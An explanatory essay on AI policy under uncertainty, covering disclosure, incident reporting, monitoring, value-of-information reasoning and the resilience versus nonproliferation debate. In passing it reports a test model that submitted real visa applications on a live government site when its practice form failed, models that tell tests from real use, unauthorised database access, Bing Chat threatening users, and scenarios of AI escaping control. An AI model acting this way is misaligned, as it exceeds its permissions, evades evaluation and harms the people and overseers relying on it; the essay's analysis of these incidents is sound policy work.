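# Transparency, Incident Reporting and Harm Monitoring as AI Policy Under Uncertainty

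## What uncertainty-reducing policy is and why it was proposed

Governments must decide what to do about artificial intelligence while the people who study it disagree about how dangerous it is. Some researchers expect AI systems to become capable enough to escape human control, and want governments to restrict them before that happens. Others see AI as a powerful technology whose effects will spread over decades and whose harms will resemble those of earlier technologies. An uncertainty-reducing policy is meant mainly to produce information about AI's use, risks or harms, not to limit AI. One example is a law that requires companies to publish how they test their systems for danger.

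The disagreement is wide, and argument has done little to narrow it. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training in prediction, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. AI has advanced a great deal in the four years since, but the dispute continues. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), a conversation with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan still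 expected the large effects to take decades.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a stronger warning from an earlier international report that if capabilities leap suddenly, waiting could make mitigation impossible. Waiting is riskier because evidence does not keep pace with the technology, for reasons the 2026 report describes. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Even for well-documented harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

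People also disagree about what to do in the meantime. One strategy, resilience, prepares society to absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. Examples include helping hospitals defend their networks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Another strategy, nonproliferation, limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two strategies conflict most directly over open-weight models, which give many people defensive tools but which nobody can recall after release.

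In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) favour resilience, reject nonproliferation, and argue that reducing uncertainty should be a policy goal in its own right. Many people who disagree with them about much else also want measures that reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor start their argument by refusing to use calculation to settle the policy question.

### The case against probability estimates

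Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis as a way to resolve the dilemma over catastrophic AI risk because they think nobody can supply the probabilities it requires. The method weights the value of each outcome by its probability, so an outcome with value *U* and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × *U*. The analyst adds up these terms for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

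A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. The insurers' estimates might shift by a fifth or so depending on which records they choose. There are no similar cases for extinction through AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable model of the phenomenon, as in a card game. Estimates of asteroid risk combine both methods. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to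 ruin world agriculture. AI has no counterpart to this physics, since the unknowns concern technical progress and how people will govern it, so critics of these forecasts regard them as guesses.

A good track record doesn't show that the guess is reliable either, because the usual scoring methods barely penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they predict, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster is slightly worse, and only on events rarer than 1%. Call the floor ε. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two under the logarithmic score is on the order of ε², while luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1. Detecting the gap takes a number of forecasts that grows like 1/ε⁴, which for a 1% floor is a hundred million.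 Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, the number grows like 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. This assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel and the number would drop to something like a hundred thousand, still far more forecasts than any person has on record.

These numbers matter because even a 1% chance of billions of deaths yields an expected loss large enough to justify stopping AI development altogether. Someone who also counts all the future lives that extinction would prevent can justify nearly anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists.

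*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, responds that probabilities complement scenario planning and help hold people accountable for what they predict. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI would probably raise the odds of catastrophe, as they assert there, if nobody can know those odds. The reader seems to be right. Estimates too unreliable to justify a restriction are also too unreliable to show that it would do harm. The objection to restriction therefore needs another basis. Narayanan and Kapoor offer one, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

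### What observation can and cannot settle

Even if we give up on estimating a probability of doom, many smaller questions remain open, and a government could find the answers to some of them. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die. You must predict the roll after seeing only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Depending on the hidden faces, the chance of a star is anything from one in six to four in six. Looking at those faces would tell you the exact chance and remove the epistemic uncertainty, but you still couldn't say what the next roll will be.

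Uncertainty about whether a particular asteroid will hit Earth comes almost entirely from ignorance, and astronomers can eventually resolve it by repeatedly measuring the asteroid's position. More information also helps predict whether two countries will be at war within ten years, but only up to a point, because the answer depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining uncertainty "irreducible error" and suggest that trained human forecasters of elections and similar events are already close to this limit. The limit can change, since better polling improves election forecasts, as they add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

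Researchers could establish how criminals use chatbots, or how often an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as operating a website) exceeds its permissions. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century depends on inventions and laws still to come, so no one can settle it by collecting reports. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that rival camps cannot agree even on how fast people are adopting AI now, and argue that effort spent on prediction is wasted until we measure the present better. They add that effects on society are harder to foresee than technical progress. They cite the harm some users suffered from flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many had predicted but that had not materialised when they wrote.

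Evidence can also settle questions that were once speculative. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that risks that were hypothetical until recently are now documented: models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. We now know that such incidents happen, but not how much worse they could get, which is the main point the two camps dispute.

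### The proposal in *AI as Normal Technology*

Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor, then a doctoral candidate there, published their essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In its fourth part, on policy, they write that they think evidence is unlikely to resolve the camps' differences in worldview, and that compromise will fail too, since a measure that might contain a superintelligence can also concentrate power in a few companies. They therefore ask policymakers to favor measures that people with very different values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false. Gathering information meets that standard more easily than restriction does, though it still imposes costs on the companies that must supply it.

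Their first recommendation is to fund research on risks, focused on what happens after a model has a dangerous ability. Most safety research, they say, studies the abilities themselves, and there is a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other hostile users actually employ AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, is less useful than it could be because its entries come from news reports and so reflect what the press chooses to cover. They would also fund adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views work on a study together.

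Monitoring of AI's use, risks and failures comes next. Research grants can pay for some of it, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it may also need regulation, since a grant does not oblige anyone to hand over data. They call such rules "evidence-seeking policies".

They also want governments to tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. Their example is "marginal risk", the risk that an open-weight model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Once officials had said they needed this comparison, researchers knew what to measure. A study showing that a model can explain something dangerous is more useful to an official if it also shows that the explanation was hard to find elsewhere.

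The last and broadest recommendation is that policymakers should count any AI policy's effect on evidence among its benefits and drawbacks, whatever the policy's purpose. This effect can be a reason to permit open-weight models, because they let independent researchers study risks directly, or to prefer closed models, because they make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

Uncertainty-reducing policy depends on warning signs appearing before the worst harms. If those harms build up through smaller failures, a government that monitors closely can change course, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to be ready to do. Monitoring is not enough if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, which is the possibility that most worries advocates of nonproliferation.

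California nonetheless adopted much of the same reasoning in its 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, which Singer and colleagues describe as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policy. In May 2026, however, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support.

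### Four instruments

Governments can gather this evidence with four main instruments, each of which brings something different into view.

Disclosure shows what a developer already knows and does. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), California's law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Because the companies write these disclosures themselves, readers learn nothing about risks the companies have failed to look for.

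Incident reporting covers things that have gone wrong. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Reports like this capture behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, provided someone notices it and passes it on.

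Outside access lets people who do not work for the developer examine a system and see how it performs under conditions the developer did not choose. For example, the medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that someone else had already spotted. For AI models, outside access often needs a safe harbor, a promise that people who test in good faith will not be punished for it.

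Post-deployment monitoring tracks how AI is used after release, including when nothing goes wrong. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied 177,000 tools for AI agents to see what people were using agents to do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite the study in noting that many agents support finance and business operations. They also report that about half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed to run in unconstrained environments, and that most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Analysts also need figures on use to calculate incident rates, which are the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Twenty stray visa applications would be alarming in a hundred attempts at filling in forms, but much less so in ten million.

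## When more information is worth waiting for

Each of these instruments takes money and effort, and harm can continue while a government waits for the results. Decision theory offers a way to judge when the wait is worthwhile. Ronald Howard, a professor at Stanford, set out the method in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*. The value of information is how much the expected loss falls when a decision can depend on a new piece of evidence. A finding that would not change the decision has no value in this sense.

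### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to restrict some AI capability. The risk is serious with probability *p*. If it is serious and the government does nothing, society loses *L*. Restricting the capability prevents this loss but makes society lose *C*, mostly in forgone benefits. Let *p* be 0.1, *L* be 100 and *C* be 20, with *L* and *C* in the same unit. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while restricting has a certain loss of 20, so the government should not restrict. Restricting is better when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, which is 0.2 here.

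Suppose perfect evidence arrives before the government decides. The government then restricts only in the one case in ten where the risk is serious, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The evidence cuts the expected loss from 10 to 2, so it is worth 8, and the government should give up no more than that to get it.

Real monitors miss some serious cases and raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches half of serious cases and also raises an alarm in 5% of harmless ones. There is a 5% chance that the risk is serious and the monitor catches it, which means a loss of 20 and adds 1 to the expected loss. There is also a 5% chance that the risk is serious and the monitor misses it, which means a loss of 100 and adds 5. False alarms, which lead the government to restrict something harmless, happen 4.5% of the time and add 0.9. The total expected loss is 6.9, so the monitor is worth 3.1.

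Evidence is worth most to people who are close to undecided. At *p* = 0.2, where restricting and doing nothing are equally good choices, perfect evidence is worth 16. At *p* = 0.01, it is worth only 0.8, and the imperfect monitor is worth nothing because the government would ignore an alarm. Even after one, the chance of a serious risk would be about 9%, below the 20% at which restricting makes sense.

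### The price of delay

So far the evidence has arrived before any harm. Suppose instead that a fraction *d* of the loss occurs before it arrives. In a serious case, society has already lost 100*d* when the government learns the truth and pays 20 to prevent the rest. The expected loss with perfect evidence is then 2 + 10*d*, and the evidence is worth 8 − 10*d*. It is worth nothing at *d* = 0.8, because by then only 20 of the loss remains and preventing it costs 20. The imperfect monitor is worth 3.1 − 5*d*, which reaches zero at *d* = 0.62, so its evidence has to arrive earlier than perfect evidence to be useful.

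The cost of acting can also rise during the wait. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that in complex systems, the information regulators want may appear only after intervention has become costlier or less effective, and that delay can cost orders of magnitude more than acting early. If restricting an established technology cost 40 instead of 20, perfect evidence would be worth 6 − 10*d*, which falls to zero once 60% of the loss has occurred. The paper advises policymakers to collect information earlier and be ready to decide before it is complete.

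Evidence can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to pause AI development for safety research. In one version, each unit gain in capability makes half of what researchers know obsolete. If the pause comes later, less of the research goes out of date, and stronger models may make the research more productive, but the earlier stages of development go ahead without its protection. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results keep their value, pausing early is best.

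### The same evidence on both sides of the threshold

For someone who puts *p* at 0.3, doing nothing now has an expected loss of 30, so restricting, with a loss of 20, is better. Perfect evidence that arrived before any harm would cut the loss from 20 to 6, so it would be worth 14, more than it is worth to the person at 0.1. But staying unrestricted until the evidence arrives has an expected loss of 6 + 30*d*, which is lower than 20 only if *d* is below about 0.47. With the imperfect monitor, the expected loss is 18.7 + 15*d*, so *d* has to be below about 0.09.

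A government that restricts a technology immediately can keep learning about it, provided the evidence does not depend on people using it, and can lift the restriction if the evidence is reassuring. Suppose perfect evidence arrives halfway through, when half the harm would have occurred without a restriction and an immediate restriction would have incurred half its cost. Suppose also that waiting until then to restrict still costs the full 20, because people have come to rely on the technology.

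| Policy | Expected loss at *p* = 0.1 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 10 | 30 |
| Restrict permanently | 20 | 20 |
| Stay unrestricted, then restrict if the risk proves serious | 7 | 21 |
| Restrict now, then lift if the risk proves harmless | 11 | 13 |

The evidence saves 3 for the person at 0.1 and 7 for the person at 0.3, so both should be willing to give something up to get it. Until it arrives, they will still disagree about what to do, because one does best by leaving the technology alone and the other by restricting it.

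Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draw a related distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food policy, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules such as model registration and incident reporting, because these produce the missing evidence. In the worked example, this holds as long as the rule costs less than the evidence is worth. They call the downside of registration practically negligible beside the risks. That is plausible for paperwork, but less obviously true of some other measures they list, such as mandatory risk assessments by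 independent third parties.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

The person at 0.1 can reasonably leave the technology alone partly because the government can restrict it later. Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights, remove that option. Economists first worked through this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development that later information might show to be a mistake. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning more will understate the case for holding back. The value they leave out is called quasi-option value, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

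In the worked example, an irrevocable release at *p* = 0.1 has an expected loss of 10, because later evidence cannot change anything. Holding the technology back until evidence arrives halfway through has an expected loss of 11, so release is slightly better. If the evidence arrived a quarter of the way through, holding back would be better, with an expected loss of 6.5. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) makes the general point that the prospect of learning always favours holding back, but the immediate benefits of going ahead can outweigh it. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that in an all-or-nothing choice the quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

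This reasoning changes if going ahead is the only way to get the evidence. Fisher and Hanemann note that an oil company may have to drill off the coast to find out whether a site holds enough oil. Biologists, however, can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought that uncertainty about environmental harm could usually be reduced without going ahead, which strengthens the case for waiting.

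Economists disagree about whether society learns about AI's risks by waiting or by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the risks become clearer over time, and conclude that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology, and that more use makes a warning more likely. Suppose, in Gans's model, that adoption brings benefits of 20 in each of two periods and does damage of 100 in each if the technology is harmful. A planner who puts the probability of harm at *p* = 0.3 and allows full adoption expects to lose 10 in the first period. But full adoption reveals any harm, so the planner can stop if the technology is harmful and continue if it is not. With the second period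 discounted by a tenth, the option to continue is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 20 = 12.6. The expected net gain is 2.6, so the planner should adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

If adoption cannot be reversed, the same planner should adopt nothing. Even a planner at 0.15, who would adopt in full if there were nothing to learn, should start with partial adoption. The case for adopting quickly in order to learn therefore depends on being able to stop and on harm being visible when it happens. It is weaker when harms are slow or when victims do not connect them with AI.

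Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model a firm may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gains than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the firm knows, by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Scaling up slowly keeps open the option to stop later. The regulator still needs a starting estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, so the policy does not avoid the dispute over *p*.

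### Four tests of an instrument

For someone below the threshold, the value of a monitor whose alarms are worth acting on is *s* × *p* × (*L*(1 − *d*) − *C*) − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *s* is the share of serious cases it catches and *f* is the share of harmless cases in which it raises a false alarm. The formula gives three tests of any instrument meant to reduce uncertainty. A fourth test is whether someone acts on the result.

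In the example at *p* = 0.1, each extra tenth of serious cases that the monitor catches adds 0.8 to its value. If a monitor that misses half of these cases reports nothing, the chance of a serious risk falls only from 10% to about 5.5%. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record was one reason why engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch.

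The value of waiting depends partly on how accurate the information is. The monitor becomes worthless if its false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 22%, because the government keeps restricting harmless things. Accuracy also suffers when the people who hold the evidence choose what to release. Casper and colleagues recount that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so outside researchers could not learn from them.

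A slower monitor is worth less, because its value falls by 0.5 for every tenth of the loss that occurs before the alarm. A slow, thorough investigation can be worth less than a rough early warning. If 60% of the loss occurs before the alarm (*d* = 0.6), perfect evidence is worth 2, less than the 3.1 that the imperfect monitor is worth if it reports at once.

Whether information is worth waiting for depends partly on whether it would change anyone's decision. Evidence can change what people believe without changing what they do. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance, so seeing it happen can raise their estimate at most 100-fold, to one in ten thousand (the article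 gives one in a thousand, which is inconsistent with its own figures). The other person had given it an 80% chance, and their estimate rises only to 10.2%. If both would restrict AI only when the risk is above 20%, neither changes position.

Some people do not intend to change position whatever the evidence. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company deny that the health risks of smoking were urgent. Casper and colleagues report that Green later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Officials can guard against this by saying in advance which findings would lead them to restrict a technology and which would lead them to lift a restriction.

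### When people dispute the numbers

The calculation assumes that *p*, *L* and *C* are known, but people dispute all three for catastrophic AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probability estimates applies directly to *p*. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that it is uncertain whether each policy would help or harm, as well as by how much. They think nonproliferation might make catastrophe more likely, whereas the example assumes that restricting prevents the loss. If they are right, a government deciding whether to impose a restriction would need evidence about its effects as well as monitoring that shows how serious the risk is.

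It isn't clear what *p* should describe. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that astronomers can estimate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

One reply is that the comparison needs only ranges. With *L* = 100 and *C* = 20, the imperfect monitor has value for anyone whose *p* lies between about 0.024 and 0.32, provided it reports before harm occurs. People within that range can disagree more than tenfold about *p* and still all benefit from the monitor. People below the range would not restrict the technology even after an alarm, and people above it would restrict it even without one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this when they ask for policies "compatible with a range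 of possible estimates" that help even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, replying under the same essay, asked that the policies also help if the risk is high. The monitor can meet both conditions, but the figures above show that at *p* = 0.3 it justifies leaving the technology unrestricted only if the evidence comes almost at once.

A range for *p* is not enough when people disagree about *L*. Suppose two people both put *p* at 1% and *C* at 20. One thinks the loss would be 100, and so would not restrict even after an alarm. The other, perhaps thinking of extinction, puts the loss at 100,000 and would restrict at any probability above 0.02%. Without an alarm, this person's estimate falls only to about 0.5%, so they restrict either way. The monitor is therefore useless to both. A monitor that caught 99% of serious cases and raised false alarms in 1% of harmless ones would be useful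 to both, because an alarm would persuade the first person to restrict and the absence of one would persuade the second not to.

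## Why advocates of resilience and of nonproliferation both support these measures

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can all benefit from accurate monitoring, as long as each would act on the results. Advocates of resilience and advocates of restriction have both asked for more transparency, separately and in two joint statements, but they have different reasons and want different information.

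### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute starts from the premise that governments can rarely tell before release what harm an AI system will do. They argue that screening systems in advance therefore works poorly. Liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterwards, works better, but it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may deter useful development. They prefer resilience, which depends on knowing what is going wrong.

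Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be. The first protects institutions such as the free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, partly through transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. The third includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for reports of harm to patients. They call transparency "unconditionally helpful" and think it requires balancing the industry's interests against everyone else's, but no compromise between the two camps. The fourth group includes open model releases, which they recommend cautiously because such releases could make a superintelligence harder to control.

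Advocates of resilience reject nonproliferation because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. Even if nonproliferation worked, they argue, a flaw in one of the few remaining models would affect everything built on it. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs, so society would know less about AI.

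In 2026, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described three features that make a government's intervention extraordinary: restricting people because of harm that officials only anticipate, burdening people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a statute that makes developers publish their safety practices needs relatively little justification. It burdens companies that may have harmed no one, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and a legislature has to pass it.

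Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes the best model at a given time from a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid. Training the best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. An ability that at first needs a world-class computing cluster is often available on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later, so keeping it from terrorists becomes more invasive and less effective over time.

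Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", during which governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or helping power companies secure their networks. Briefly delaying the release of a dangerous ability lengthens the buffer, as does anticipating the ability. Toner therefore welcomes trials in which companies test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but does not call for a legal duty to disclose the results. Such a duty would fit the argument, since power companies and hospitals cannot prepare for an ability that its developer does not disclose. Toner limits the argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

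### The argument for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang take the opposite view of attack and defence. They think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. Rival governments can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so states must limit what terrorists can do.

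Much of the nonproliferation plan depends on observation. Chip sellers would apply for licences that name the buyer, cameras would confirm that chips were still in the datacentre, and the chips would report their location. Governments would test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But the transparency is mainly for governments. States would inspect each other's datacentres to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, and AI inspectors might report only whether a site complied. Companies would share information about security incidents with each other and with government agencies.

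Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect research ideas as well as model weights, and their nonproliferation proposals include no duty to publish safety practices or incidents, so it would be wrong to count them as supporters of public disclosure. They are closer to Toner on timing, because they see nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives policymakers time to make society more resilient.

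Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues want to use evidence to decide when and where to restrict AI. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a way to delay that until 2040. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The United States and China could slow down together, but only if each could check that the other was complying, so the plan would open nearly all frontier research to everyone. If people saw something they disliked, they would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes that line in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*.

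Kokotajlo's group fits only partly under nonproliferation. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's plan aims for several companies in several countries to reach comparable capabilities. It would keep weights secret but publish the methods for producing them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect both.

### The two joint statements

Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Kokotajlo wrote TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. They still disagreed about the bill, but they agreed that the most advanced research now happens inside a few companies that rarely publish it. If the public does not know what companies are building, it could pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They chose transparency because it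 has less downside than other regulation and is more likely to win wide support.

They proposed four measures, as law or as voluntary commitments. A company would announce when a model in development reached a major new capability, as measured by the company's own safety plan, without revealing how. The government's AI Safety Institute could relay the news without naming the company. Companies would publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, so that users could tell an intended behaviour from a fault. They would also publish their safety cases, their arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, but could remove sensitive passages and would not need a regulator's approval. The fourth measure was legal protection for employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

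Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the *AI 2027* team. It grew out of a CSET workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both groups want frontier developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and outside researchers to have safe harbors. They also agree that very rapid gains in capability would be dangerous if they happened in secret, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence.

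Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang signed neither statement. The documented agreement is between critics of restriction and people who want to slow AI down openly, so it is weaker evidence of what those who want AI research kept secret would support.

### Capabilities or harms

A developer can report that a model has gained a dangerous ability, or that it has hurt someone. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about use and harm. They note that GPT-4's reported top-tenth score on the bar exam showed very little about whether it could practise law, and in the Asterisk statement they extend this doubt to most benchmarks. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors treat some benchmarks, such as the research engineering test RE-Bench, as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. If a company disclosed a large jump in its RE-Bench score, Kokotajlo would be alarmed, while Narayanan and Kapoor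 would ask what had happened in real use.

Reports of harm have a different weakness. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, during which no customer can suffer harm from it or complain. This is why Ball and Kokotajlo want an announcement when the company first observes a capability, though a company could still write its safety plan so that few capabilities count as major. Another remedy is to limit the gap between companies' internal and public models. The AI Futures Project proposes this too, and it appeals even to a critic who objects to much of the group's plan in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*

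Toner's argument shows why early notice of a capability also matters to people who worry about misuse. If governments learn of a capability only after criminals have harmed someone with it, the adaptation buffer is already over. But some failures appear only in use. General capability tests would not have revealed the fault in Epic's sepsis tool, which looked accurate until hospitals relied on it.

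### Who may see the information

Ball and Kokotajlo feared that only AI companies and the highest officials might know about the most capable systems, a situation they thought inconsistent with republican government. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more that terrorists and other hostile groups will obtain such information. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

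The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out the trade-off, comparing four regimes for frontier research and estimating how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Regime | Who sees the research | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public, immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for the public | 47% |
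| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable |

More openness helps secret projects, which can use the leaked algorithms, but it also improves regulation. The AI Futures Project thinks poor regulation is the greater danger, because officials who can consult only company employees will get advice from people with a conflict of interest. It also expects companies to race less if rivals can copy every advance immediately. The group acknowledges that its estimates are very rough, and none of its members is a security expert.

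A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* wanted almost the opposite, restricting advanced research to people with security clearances and making it a crime to pass it on. The commenter expected an open research community to find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which limits on datacentres would not prevent. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions on speech would probably leave the public less able to judge AI's risks.

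This dispute is mostly about algorithms. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's compromise, a company would disclose that a capability exists but not how it achieved it, which gives rivals much less to copy. Many incident reports pose an even smaller problem, although a detailed account of a security breach could help the next attacker.

### Whether open weights help or hinder observation

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check customers' identities, block dangerous requests and cut off people who try to misuse the model. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on these safeguards, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. The developer can also no longer see most incidents, because people run the model on their own machines. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree to ban the release of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

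However, outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking its developer for permission. The AI Futures Project proposes a way to get that benefit without releasing the weights. They would stay in guarded datacentres, where anyone could buy computing time and run experiments, even on a partly trained model. Researchers could learn more from such access than from finished weights, but it depends on an agreement between the United States and China that does not exist. Until one does, the better choice between open and closed weights depends on whether officials most need to find flaws in models or to learn how criminals use them.

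### Before restriction, or instead of it

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want monitoring instead of restriction, though they advise governments to be ready to change course. The AI Futures Project wants monitoring to guide restrictions. Séb Krier, who favours trial and error, objected that the group's plan fixes too much in advance. The group answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that open research would let academics and the public see the evidence from each trial, which only company staff see now.

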